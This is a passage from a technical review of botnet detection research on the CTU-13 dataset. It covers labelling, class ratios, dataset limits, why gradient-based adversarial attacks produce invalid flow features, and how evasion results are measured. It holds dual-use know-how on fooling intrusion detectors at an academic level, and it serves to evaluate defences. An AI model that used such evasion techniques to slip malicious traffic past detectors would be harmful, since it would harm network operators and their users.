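Like Apruzzese and colleagues, Ongun and colleagues counted background traffic as benign, which gave them millions of examples from a real campus. This choice also makes some correct alerts look like false alarms and can teach the detector to ignore traffic from any other infected computers on campus, though nobody knows how often this happens.

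*Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022) counted only verified normal traffic as benign. This avoids the doubtful labels but leaves a small sample, which is unusual because much of it comes from routers, proxies and the laboratory's own computers. A detector could learn to recognise those particular machines instead of normal behaviour. The balance of the data also changes, and scenario 9 would have about six malicious flows for every benign one.

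Researchers also have to choose which traffic to label malicious. CTU-13 labels all of an infected machine's traffic as botnet, including routine Windows activity such as downloading updates and looking up addresses. Ongun and colleagues measured how much the choice of label matters for Rbot by training a random forest on scenarios 10 and 11 and testing it on scenario 4. The F1 score was 0.44 when all the bot's connections counted as malicious, and 1.0 when only its connections to the flood's victim did. The narrower label is rarely available because someone has to work out by hand which connections belonged to the attack.

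### Fixed ratios and missing families

Across CTU-13, there are about 45 benign flows for every malicious one. Apruzzese and colleagues built training sets with 20. The ratio in the training set affects how readily a detector raises an alert, and the ratio in the test set has a direct effect on precision. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.2% of benign ones. (These are invented numbers.) Its precision and F1 score then depend on the test set as follows:

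| Benign flows per malicious flow | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 619 (as in scenario 4) | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The detector is the same in every row. Its detection rate and the area under its ROC curve (AUC) stay the same because neither depends on how common malicious flows are. This helps explain how the forest in *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models* could have an AUC of 0.97 and an F1 score of 0.46.

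That paper keeps the natural share of botnet flows, about 2.5%, and argues that other studies inflate their results by balancing the classes. Its preferred measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate as the threshold changes. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and the forest scored 0.54.

Apruzzese and colleagues sensibly left out Sogou. A 20% test set would have contained about 13 of its 63 malicious flows, so a single miss would have lowered the detection rate by almost eight percentage points. But their average therefore covers only six of the seven families.

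Other selections change the mix of botnets more. *Tracking Temporal Evolution of Network Activity for Botnet Detection* kept Sogou but used only scenarios 6, 7, 10, 11 and 12. None of these contains Neris, which produced more than half of all malicious flows in CTU-13, and Rbot accounts for about 94% of the malicious flows in these five scenarios.

### Why Rbot and Virut scored so poorly in one study

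*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) used Chernikova and Oprea's network design and traffic aggregation method. Before any attack, the AUC was 97.5% for Neris, 80.0% for Virut and 63.5% for Rbot. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

The neural network is a more likely cause of the poor detection of Rbot than the malware itself. The sizes of the Rbot datasets match Ongun and colleagues' counts for training on scenarios 10 and 11 and testing on scenario 4. On that split, their random forest had an AUC of 94% with the broad labels and 100% with the narrow ones. Chernikova and Oprea had chosen the neural network's design for Neris and trained it for 50 passes through the data, while Dyrmishi and colleagues used 10.

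The test sets were also small. The Rbot test set had 122 malicious examples, going by Ongun and colleagues' counts. For Virut, the reported size and botnet share imply a few dozen.

These baselines matter for judging attacks. Evading a detector that barely separates bots from other machines is weak evidence that an attack is effective, because the detector would miss many bots anyway.

### Criticisms of CTU-13

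CTU-13 contains few infected machines. Nine of its thirteen scenarios have only one, and the Czech Technical University team reused machines across scenarios. The university's notes list 147.32.84.165 as an infected address in scenario 10, and the bot in scenario 1 has the same address. A detector that uses source addresses as a feature could score very well by memorising this address.

The botnet labels in CTU-13 are based on addresses, so including addresses among the features reveals the label. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) avoids this problem on other data. It labels a flow as command-and-control traffic if the destination is on a published list of malicious addresses, then excludes everything used for labelling from the features.

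Ports are a less obvious giveaway. For Neris, the eight most important features in Ongun and colleagues' random forest all concerned port 25, which carries email. For Rbot, the most important feature concerned port 161, which Rbot's flood used. Ongun and colleagues count this as a success because the model learned the signs of each attack without expert help. But Neris's values for these features would change a lot if it stopped sending spam, and a flood can use another port. Oškera and colleagues advise users of their own dataset to leave out addresses, ports and protocols, because these often don't carry over to other networks.

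The malware dates from 2011 and ran on Windows XP, which CTU-13's makers chose because it was then the system malware targeted most. Oškera and colleagues argue that botnets have changed too much since then for CTU-13 to represent current threats, and that most of its scenarios are too short for studying persistent contact with a controller. In 2025, their detector, which looks for connections that repeat at regular intervals, detected more than 90% of command-and-control traffic in their new dataset for most window lengths, but often less than 60% in CTU-13, where many bots weren't active long enough for a pattern to show.

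Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann (2025), in *MAWIFlow Benchmark*, object that intrusion datasets commonly rely on synthetic traffic, which lacks the variety of real traffic and its changes over time. CTU-13 contains real malware and real campus traffic, but its longest scenario lasts less than three days, so it captures little of that change.

*Aiming to Catch'Em All*, an article from the Slovak research institute KInIT, calls outdated data arguably the most pressing issue in the field. It says many teams still simulate their traffic because real traffic is hard to label and raises privacy concerns. CTU-13's huge background class and unpublished router recordings illustrate both difficulties.

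Stratosphere Laboratory cites CTU-13's continued use in its favour. Continued use is a good reason to compare methods on the dataset, provided the papers also share features, splits and labels, but it is not evidence that a detector trained on CTU-13 would catch a current bot. In evasion research, the dataset's age matters less for testing whether an attack can fool a given model than for drawing conclusions about real networks.

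### Newer collections

The closest successor to CTU-13 is CTU-SME-11, which Bendl, Valeros and Garcia (2023) recorded in Prague over seven days in February 2023. It covers 11 devices, including desktop computers, phones and smart devices. The team infected them with malware or exposed them to attacks from the internet, and used factory resets to restore normal behaviour.

The people using the devices consented and stayed off their personal accounts, so the team could publish the full packet recordings with labelled Zeek logs. In the thesis *A Network Dataset of Normal, Malware, Attack, and Background Traffic*, Bendl hopes the dataset will become a new benchmark. The dataset's labels are more complete than CTU-13's, but its 11 devices can't reproduce the variety of a university network.

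Stratosphere Laboratory's *Aposemat IoT-23* has 325 million labelled flows from 2018 and 2019. It covers household and similar internet-connected devices, and only 3 of its 23 recordings are benign.

Oškera and colleagues built the most recent of these collections, *CESNET-CC25* (2025). It has 32 botnet recordings, 29 of them from the Mirai, Gafgyt and Hailbot families, and about 194 million benign flows from a Czech internet provider's network. There are roughly 1,200 benign flows for every botnet flow, a much higher ratio than in CTU-13.

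However, the team recorded the bots in a laboratory and the benign traffic on the provider's network. Oškera and colleagues warn that the gaps between packets may differ for that reason alone, so a detector could learn where the traffic was recorded instead of how it behaved. CTU-13 largely avoids this problem because the same university router recorded both the bot traffic and all other traffic.

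## Why attacks designed for images fail on flow features

The standard methods for fooling a neural network come from image recognition, and researchers have applied several of them to flow detectors with little change. These methods can make a detector mislabel almost any vector, but the altered vector usually describes impossible traffic, such as a set of connections whose average size is larger than their maximum size. On a neural network trained on CTU-13, one of the strongest methods got every malicious example labelled benign, but none of the altered examples satisfied the basic rules of network traffic.

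### Three attacks from image recognition

All three attacks are white-box and use the model's gradient. They start from a vector $x$ with the correct label $y$. The first two also use the model's loss $J$, which measures how wrong its output is. The model's trained parameters are written $\theta$.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

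The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every feature moves up or down by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from a linear model. If the model has $n$ features and the average size of their weights is $m$, these moves change its score by $\varepsilon m n$. With enough features, tiny moves can therefore add up to a large change in the score. In one example, ε = 0.007 changed the label of a photograph, and that is about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

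Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step with a smaller step size α:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if a step goes too far. With a budget of 0.10 and steps of 0.03, for example, four steps in the same direction would shift a feature by 0.12, and the projection would reduce that shift to 0.10.

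Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD a standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that it reached a similar loss almost every time. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from images, but it suggests that PGD is good at finding inputs that a network gets wrong.

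The third attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, appeared in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They developed it to break a defence called defensive distillation. Instead of working within a fixed budget, it looks for a small change δ that gives the input a chosen label $t$. Chernikova and Oprea give this form:

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert\delta\rVert_2 + c \cdot \max\left(0,\; \max_{k \neq t} Z_k(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta)\right)$$

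$Z_k$ is the network's raw score for label $k$. The first term is the L2 distance, which penalises large changes. The second term is positive as long as some other label outscores $t$, and zero once $t$ has the highest score. The constant $c$ sets how much getting the label $t$ matters relative to keeping the distance small. Against a detector, $t$ would be "benign".

### What the formulas take for granted

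The three formulas treat the input as a list of numbers that can each change freely without affecting the others. This is nearly true of an image, because one pixel can get brighter while its neighbours stay the same. But many flow features are calculated from the same packets, so they cannot change separately.

The web request described earlier had 10 packets, 908 bytes and a duration of 0.254 seconds. Suppose an attack shifts each feature by 10% in the direction that makes the flow look more benign. (The directions are invented, and a real attack would work on rescaled values.)

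| Feature | Original | After the attack | Value implied by the first three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Bytes | 908 | 817 | 817 |
| Duration | 0.254 s | 0.279 s | 0.279 s |
| Bytes per packet | 90.8 | 99.9 | 74.3 |
| Packets per second | 39.4 | 35.4 | 39.4 |

No flow can have the values in the third column, because 817 bytes in 11 packets is 74.3 bytes per packet, not 99.9. The attack raised bytes per packet to make the flow look benign, but the correct value is lower than the original, so correcting it doesn't make the attack work.

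elShehaby and Matrawy (2023), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, a review they revised in March 2026, give another example. An attacker cannot make a flow last longer while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Strictly, this holds only if the number of packets stays the same.

The formulas also allow any value within the range. This causes little trouble for images, because pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and rounding to the nearest one barely changes the picture. Packet counts must also be whole numbers, but for a flow with a single packet, the smallest possible increase doubles the count. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that a yes-or-no flag already set to 1 can't increase, and that some protocol numbers don't belong to any protocol. An attack can also change the one-hot columns for TCP,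 UDP and ICMP from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which is invalid because a connection uses only one of these protocols.

A third assumption is that a small distance means a change that nobody notices. Mądry and colleagues chose their allowed changes to capture which images look alike to a person. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) explains that the distance limit is meant to preserve an image's meaning, so if a person would still give the altered image the same label, the model should too. A distance limit on flow features does not guarantee that meaning is preserved. Mail servers normally listen on port 25, so a bot that switched to port 26 would make a tiny numerical change and fail to deliver its spam. But a bot could often send a lot of extra data without anyone noticing.

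Rescaling makes the distances even harder to interpret. In the experiment on network depth described earlier, elShehaby and Matrawy used ε = 0.1 on features divided by their standard deviation, so each feature moved by a tenth of a standard deviation. In CTU-13's first scenario, the median flow lasts 0.001 seconds and the mean is 432 seconds, which implies a standard deviation of at least about 432 seconds. With the same scaling, ε = 0.1 would shift every duration by at least 43 seconds. The median flow's duration would become either negative or more than 40,000 times as long.

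Being inconspicuous can still matter if people check suspicious cases by hand. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy note that researchers have proposed several ways to measure it for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as flow records). Nobody had tested those measures against human judgement, so the three used the most established one, the L2 distance.

Finally, the formulas assume that the attacker can submit the altered vector directly to the classifier. This works for images because a list of pixel values is a picture, which anyone can save and send. A flow vector, however, is a summary that the defender's own software computes from packets, so an outside attacker can only send different packets and hope that they produce the intended summary.

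### The rules that a flow vector obeys

Chernikova and Oprea sorted the dependencies between features into types so that an attack program could handle each type with its own update rule. The table shows the main types, along with immutable features, in slightly simplified notation and with illustrative examples.

| Type | Formula | Example from network flows |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $a \le x_i \le b$ | A duration is never negative |
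| Ratio | $a x_j \le x_i \le b x_j$ | If a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, 10 packets hold at most 15,000 |
| One-hot | each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and their sum is 1 | A flow uses exactly one transport protocol |
| Minimum, average, maximum | $x_{min} \le x_{avg} \le x_{max}$ | The shortest connection in a time window lasts no longer than the average one |
| Linear | $\sum_i w_i x_i = C$ | Total bytes minus outgoing bytes minus incoming bytes is zero |
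| Non-linear | $x_i - x_j / x_k = 0$ | Bytes per packet equals bytes divided by packets |
| Immutable | $x'_i = x_i$ | The attacker can't change how many bytes an outside server sends back |

The types also combine. For example, a feature may be the average of several ratios, so it must lie between the smallest and largest of them.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses the aggregated version of CTU-13, which has 756 features for each machine and time window. It treats 324 of these as immutable, leaving 432 that the attacker can change. The features must also satisfy 360 relations, 326 linear and 34 non-linear. One type of relation caps the size of a packet at 1,500 bytes.

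The 2024 paper by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy describes all 360 relations as linear. The two counts may reflect different ways of writing the same rules. For example, the non-linear rule "bytes divided by packets is at most 1,500" can be rewritten in linear form as "bytes are at most 1,500 times packets" if there is at least one packet.

Some of these rules are certain and others are judgements. A minimum can't exceed a maximum on any network, but the 1,500-byte cap is only the usual limit on Ethernet. Chernikova and Oprea took the allowed range of each continuous feature from their training data, which would rule out a possible connection that was longer than any in the recordings. Simonetto and colleagues also required that the number of connections never fall, presumably so that the bot keeps doing its work, but a bot could do the same work more slowly.

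Whether a feature is immutable depends on the attacker. elShehaby and Matrawy's review treats features of the return traffic as immutable because the receiving system determines them. That makes sense for an attack on somebody else's server, but in a botnet the same person may run both the bot and the controller that answers it. Chernikova and Oprea assume that the attacker controls the outside address, although in their attack it sends nothing back. An adversarial example is therefore valid only under a particular list of rules, and a different list could change the result.

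### What happened when researchers tried the attacks

Simonetto and colleagues tested PGD on a neural network that separated botnet from legitimate traffic almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.997. They attacked the 389 malicious test examples the network had labelled correctly. They say PGD used gradients only for features the attacker could change, so it would not fail simply because it altered immutable ones.

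They then tried a repair. After PGD had produced a misleading vector, they used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to look for a nearby vector that satisfied all the rules and stayed within the budget. They also attacked a random forest, using an extended version of an older method by Papernot and colleagues that ignores the rules. The results were as follows:

| Attack | Model | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
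|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Neural network | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PGD, then repair | Neural network | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Papernot attack | Random forest | 79.4% | 13.0% | 0% |

All the examples PGD produced evaded the neural network, but none were valid. The repair made them all valid, but the network then classified them all as malicious. Against the forest, most of the altered examples were valid and some evaded detection, but no valid example did.

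A tight budget did not cause the failure. Simonetto and colleagues allowed an L2 distance of 4, when the largest possible distance between two of these vectors is about 27.5. They also tried budgets from 0.5 to 8 and report similar results for CTU-13. Varying the number of iterations didn't help PGD either, with or without the repair.

PGD probably fails in large part because there are so many rules, and breaking any one of them makes an example invalid. If an attack had a 99% chance of satisfying each of 360 rules, and the rules were independent, only about 2.7% of its examples would satisfy them all. The rules in CTU-13 overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. Exact equalities are even harder to satisfy, because a step that changes each feature separately will almost never preserve them.

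The repair failed for a different reason. The optimisation program searched for a valid vector near the one PGD had found, but did not require the new vector to fool the detector. Moving to the nearest valid point can easily undo the changes that made the example misleading, as with bytes per packet in the web request.

These attacks also did poorly outside network traffic. On loan applications, PGD fooled the model 22.2% of the time but never produced a valid example. Attacks that ignore the relations between features can occasionally succeed when there are few of them. On a phishing dataset with only 14 such relations, the Papernot attack produced valid examples that fooled the model for 8.5% of phishing web addresses.

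However, a search method that Simonetto and colleagues designed around the rules fooled the CTU-13 network with valid examples every time. The obstacle was the use of gradients. In 2024, even gradient attacks with the rules built in left the accuracy of five newer networks on CTU-13 unchanged.

Chernikova and Oprea's second test shows in detail how an image attack goes wrong. It used no CTU-13 data. A company gave them 89 features for each web domain that machines on its network had contacted, and they trained a neural network to recognise malicious domains. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network in 98% of cases at an L2 distance of 20, but its examples were inconsistent. They printed this one:

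| Feature | Original | After the attack | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses contacting the domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per address | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Average ratio of received to sent bytes | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
| Maximum ratio | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Minimum ratio | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

Only one address contacted the domain, so the average number of connections per address must equal the total, and the average, maximum and minimum ratios must be identical. The altered ratios would still pass a check that only requires the average to lie between the minimum and the maximum. Even the column of consistent values contains 233.56 connections, which is impossible because a connection count must be a whole number.

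Chernikova and Oprea also tried repairing such examples. For each group of dependent features, they kept the attack's value for one representative feature and recalculated the others from it. At a distance of 20, only 2 of 412 malicious domains still evaded the network. (The paper gives this as 0.005%, but 2 of 412 is about 0.5%.) Their own attack, which kept the features consistent at every step, succeeded far more often on the same domains.

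Repair failed almost completely in both tests, even though they used different data, attacks and repair methods. That is fairly good evidence against running an image attack and fixing the result afterwards. Adjusting the features after every step worked for Chernikova and Oprea's attack, but Simonetto and colleagues built a version of PGD that did this and it still produced no valid examples on CTU-13.

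### From a feature vector back to real traffic

Even with a feature vector that satisfies every rule, an attacker still needs packets that produce it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of real objects the problem space and write φ for the function that turns an object $z$ into its feature vector $x$. For a flow detector, $z$ would be the packets of a connection, and φ would cover both the flow exporter and the feature calculation.

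For images, an attacker can work backwards from the altered vector to a picture. For software and many other kinds of object, φ has no inverse, because several objects can share one vector and some vectors match no object. Flows have both problems. The same 908 bytes can be divided among 10 packets in many ways, and the altered web request in the first table matches no set of packets. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. In the hardest cases, φ is also not differentiable, so the attacker can't trace the gradient back from the features to the object.

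An attacker therefore has to change the object itself and see what happens to the features. Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone who designs such an attack should state four constraints:

- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make. For example, a bot can send additional packets but can't take back those it has already sent.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does its job. Nobody can check this in general for software, so they define it as passing a chosen set of tests.
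- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which often takes human judgement to verify.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives any cleaning or filtering before the model sees the object.

Meeting these constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. Suppose a bot keeps a connection open to increase its duration. Zeek closes the record of a connection that stays idle for too long, so the bot also has to send more packets, which changes the packet count, the byte count and several ratios. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features and write the final vector as

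$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $T$ is the change to the object, $\delta^*$ is the change that a feature-space attack would have chosen, and $\eta$ is the side effects. The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can either help or harm the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. If $\delta^*$ was already the most effective change that the feature rules allowed, the side effects can only weaken the attack or leave it equally strong.

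It is hard to alter malicious network traffic without breaking the attack it carries. elShehaby and Matrawy's review gives the example of changing a length or a flag in a packet's header without changing the rest of the packet to match. The receiving computer discards the faulty packet, so the attack never arrives. Altering a packet's content can also break the attack. For example, a malicious database command may no longer work once its text has changed. They add that published attacks on network traffic generally haven't checked whether the altered traffic still does harm.

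Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on real objects can succeed only if a feature-space attack succeeds under the corresponding feature rules. An attack on real objects certainly exists if a feature-space attack succeeds and the attacker can also produce every allowed feature change by changing the object. Attackers can do this with images, because they can set each pixel separately, but generally not with flows.

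This affects how to read experiments that alter only features, such as elShehaby and Matrawy's in 2025. A detector that fails such a test may still catch everything an attacker could actually send. One that resists every allowed change also resists real evasion attempts, provided the rules allow every change a real attacker could make. Rules that exclude any duration missing from the training data, for example, could leave a real attack outside the set of changes that the researchers tested.

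Attacks are harder without an inverse, but still possible. Working with a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues added code from harmless apps to malware and evaded both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, usually within a few minutes per app. However, that classifier's features only record whether an app contains certain components, so adding one has a fairly predictable effect. Flow features include totals, averages and ratios, and one extra packet can change many of them at once. The Android result is therefore only weak evidence about how easily a bot could evade a flow detector.

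### Image and network models compared in 2025 and 2026

elShehaby and Matrawy's 2025 experiment also compared the two fields directly. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers on flows and on images of handwritten digits, then attacked both sets with the fast gradient sign method. The table shows the results at ε = 0.1.

| Hidden layers | Flows: detection rate | Flows: accuracy | Digits: accuracy before the attack | Digits: accuracy under attack |
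|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 93.9% | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 90.6% | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 32.5% | 86.5% | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 0% | 80.0% | 89.5% | 45.1% |

Adding layers made the flow detectors much easier to fool but had little effect on the digit classifiers, where deeper networks did slightly better. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this difference to the number of inputs. A digit image has 784 pixels, which give an attacker many options at any network depth, while their flow vectors had only 78 features. They argue that a shallow network with so few inputs gives an attacker few options and that each added layer creates more.

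The first half of that explanation fits Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, in which the combined effect of many small changes grows with the number of inputs. The second half is a guess that the experiment didn't test separately. The deeper networks also had wider layers, so depth was not the only difference.

The accuracy columns misleadingly make the flow detectors look much tougher than the digit networks, because about four-fifths of the test flows were benign and still counted as correct. The budgets aren't equivalent. A budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the range from black to white for digits, but a tenth of a standard deviation for flows, and some rescaled flow features ranged as far as 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. The digit networks were also weak to begin with, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' network had already labelled more than 99% of such digits correctly in 2014.

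elShehaby and Matrawy report no check on whether their altered flows were valid. In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) warn that ignoring the limits on flow features risks overstating how vulnerable these detectors are. They note that image features are largely independent, whereas the ports, addresses and services in a flow record have to be valid and consistent with each other. Many earlier studies, they say, ignored these limits or applied only some of them.

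elShehaby and Matrawy go further in their review and describe the constraints as a natural line of defence, because they leave an attacker fewer features to change. Not everyone agrees. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Sheatsley and colleagues which found that network constraints did not make models significantly more robust. The search method that fooled the CTU-13 network while obeying all the rules supports Sheatsley and colleagues, at least for attackers who know the model's scores and can alter its features directly.

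## How evasion is measured

Most evasion experiments count how many altered malicious samples a detector misses. But papers differ in which samples they count and how they treat altered samples that break the feature constraints. Depending on these choices, the same attack can be reported as a complete failure or a complete success.

### One experiment, several percentages

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 malicious flows and detects 950 of them. An attack alters those 950, and the detector now labels 600 of them benign. Only 200 of the 600 satisfy the feature constraints. (The numbers are invented.)

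| Measure | Calculation | Counting all altered flows | Counting only valid ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | newly missed ÷ attacked | 600/950 = 63% | 200/950 = 21% |
| Robust accuracy on attacked flows | still detected ÷ attacked | 350/950 = 37% | 750/950 = 79% |
| Detection rate under attack | still detected ÷ all malicious | 350/1,000 = 35% | 750/1,000 = 75% |

A fourth measure, the validity rate, is the share of altered flows that satisfy the constraints, whether or not they fool the detector. If 500 of the 950 altered flows are valid, the rate is 53%. A paper could then also report that 40% of valid flows evade detection (200 of 500), which makes the same attack look almost twice as successful as the 21% figure for all altered flows (200 of 950).

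An attack's success rate can be converted into a detection rate, and vice versa. If the detector catches a share $d$ of malicious samples before the attack and the attack succeeds on a share $s$ of those, the detection rate afterwards is $d(1-s)$. With $d = 0.95$ and $s = 0.21$, for example, it is 0.95 × 0.79 = 0.75. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues reduced the detection rate of a network called VIME on CTU-13 from 95.1% to 40.8%, so their attack succeeded on 57% of the samples that VIME had detected.

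Papers use the term "robust accuracy" for both of the lower rows. Simonetto and colleagues count samples that the model missed before the attack as errors, so their robust accuracy on botnet samples is the detection rate under attack. In 2022, Dyrmishi and colleagues divided by the number of adversarial examples. By this measure, their Rbot detector, which was not much better than guessing, had a robust accuracy of 84.85%, while their excellent Neris detector had 0%.

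The Rbot percentage matches 28 of 33, 56 of 66 or 84 of 99 examples, but no whole number out of the 122 malicious examples that the test set probably contained. The score therefore probably excluded the examples that the detector had missed before the attack. If so, the detector caught between 23% and 69% of all the malicious examples under attack.

A low score under attack can also mislead if the score before the attack isn't reported. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests on CTU-13, a network called TabNet had a robust accuracy of 0.2% after adversarial training. The retrained network had detected only 0.2% of botnet samples before the attack, so the attack didn't cause the low score.

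### What to do with invalid examples

In Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 test of PGD, the network misclassified every altered example, but none of the examples was valid. Its robust accuracy is therefore 0% if invalid examples count as successful attacks and 100% if they don't.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) use the second rule in *Tabular Bench*, a benchmark of more than 200 models. They replace any invalid example with the original, which the model had classified correctly, and count the prediction as correct. They argue that a monitoring system would quarantine an input that breaks the constraints. The argument is stronger for network flows, because no traffic produces an invalid feature vector.

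The drawback is that robust accuracy under this rule is informative only if the attack is good at producing valid examples. Otherwise, a vulnerable detector can look robust. The network had 100% robust accuracy against PGD, but a search method built around the constraints fooled it every time.

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues reported three figures for each attack: the share of original inputs for which it met the constraints within the distance limit, the share for which it fooled the model, and the share for which it did both at once. Only the third measures success, but the other two show where a failed attack went wrong.

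Search methods return many candidates for each original, so the columns need careful reading. Against the CTU-13 random forest, the search found valid candidates for 100% of the originals and misleading ones for 7.62%, but candidates that were both valid and misleading for only 5.41%. With one candidate per original, every candidate would be valid and the last two figures would be equal. Success here means that at least one candidate worked. This is a fair measure for an attacker who can test candidates on a copy of the detector, but it overstates the success of one who has to pick a candidate blindly.

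Even a valid example may not be realistic, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out.

### Why distance limits don't compare

Researchers have used at least three L2 limits on the aggregated version of CTU-13. Dyrmishi and colleagues used 12 in 2022, a value taken from Chernikova and Oprea. Simonetto and colleagues used 4 in 2021 and 0.5 in 2024. These limits are on different scales, so a limit of 12 does not necessarily give the attacker 24 times as much room as a limit of 0.5.

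Suppose, with invented numbers, that connection durations range from 0 to 3,600 seconds and have a standard deviation of 600 seconds. Dividing by the standard deviation makes an added 60 seconds a change of 0.1, while scaling the range to run from 0 to 1 makes it a change of 0.017. The same 60 seconds would use up six times as much of the budget with the first method.

The limit of 4 applies to features scaled from 0 to 1. It allows attacks as different as moving 16 features from one extreme to the other and moving all 432 changeable features by about 0.19 each.

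The limit of 12 was almost certainly set for features with a range wider than 0 to 1. Chernikova and Oprea's attack changed the features of at most about three ports per example. On a scale from 0 to 1, those changes could add up to a distance of no more than about 8.5, so raising the limit from 10 to 12 would have made no difference, but it made a large one. The 2024 paper applies its limit of 0.5 to all four of its datasets and does not report how the features were scaled.

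Dyrmishi and colleagues acknowledge that raw distances are hard to compare across datasets and propose a ratio, which they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

The size of an attack's change to a sample can be measured as $D(x, \hat{x}) / D(x, x^{nn})$, where $D$ is the Euclidean distance, $x$ the original sample, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, and $x^{nn}$ the nearest real sample that the model correctly labels benign. On Neris, this ratio averaged 0.49 for FENCE, Chernikova and Oprea's attack, and 0.12 for PGD. On average, FENCE therefore moved a sample a distance about half that to the nearest correctly labelled benign sample.

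The ratio is an improvement because multiplying every feature by the same number leaves it unchanged. But rescaling some features more than others, or adding benign samples to the dataset, still changes the ratio.

### How much work the attack took

Search effort can matter far more than distance. In the 2021 experiment, the search succeeded on 12.92% of CTU-13 examples after 100 rounds, 99.48% after 500 and 100% after 1,000. Simonetto and colleagues saw the same thing in 2024 with a network called RLN:

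| What they varied | Setting | RLN's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance limit, with 100 search rounds | 0.5 | 94.0% |
| | 5 | 94.0% |
| Search rounds, with a limit of 0.5 | 100 | 94.0% |
| | 200 | 24.1% |
| | 1,000 | 0.0% |

Anyone who stopped at 100 rounds would have called RLN robust.

The number of model scores in a round also varies between attacks. The 2024 search creates 100 new candidates per round and scores each one with the model, so 100 rounds take about 10,000 scores per sample and 1,000 rounds take about 100,000. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this easily, but one who had to query the real detector would need far more than the 1,000 queries that NIST gives as a typical ceiling for recent black-box methods.

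Computing time depends on the hardware, so it is mainly useful for comparisons within a paper. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.12 seconds per botnet example for PGD and 0.95 seconds for FENCE.

The most useful measure for a defender is probably how much traffic the attacker has to add. Chernikova and Oprea report that at distance limits above 10, all their successful attacks needed at most 12 additional connections. Connections vary in size, however, so this count doesn't show how much data the attacker sends. Their example of an added connection carries 112,404 bytes, and 12 of that size would add about 1.35 MB.

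### Would random changes have worked?

A high success rate is less impressive if random changes do nearly as well. Chernikova and Oprea tested two random baselines in 2019. The first changes randomly chosen features, and the second also randomizes the size of each change.

On single CTU-13 connections, the attack evaded detection 100% of the time, compared with 73% for the fully random baseline at the same distance limit. Most of the attack's success therefore required no knowledge of the model, which suggests that it was due more to a fragile detector than to a clever attack. On the aggregated features, both baselines did poorly, so the attack's success there is better evidence that its method works.

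Against a separate classifier of malicious web domains, the attack succeeded 98.3% of the time at a distance of 20, compared with 91.7% for the first baseline and 57% for the second. Choosing the right changes to the features improved the success rate far more than choosing the right features, which added little.

A random baseline would be especially useful for the 2026 study by Raj and colleagues, in which a random forest's accuracy dropped sharply at the smallest budget and changed little further at larger ones. They describe a test with random noise of similar sizes but report no figures for it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forest failed because the changes were carefully chosen or would have failed after almost any change.

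### False alarms and undetected infections

Many papers report results only for the malicious class. This is reasonable when comparing attacks on a fixed detector, but it can badly mislead when comparing defences, because a detector that flagged all traffic as malicious would have a robust accuracy of 100%.

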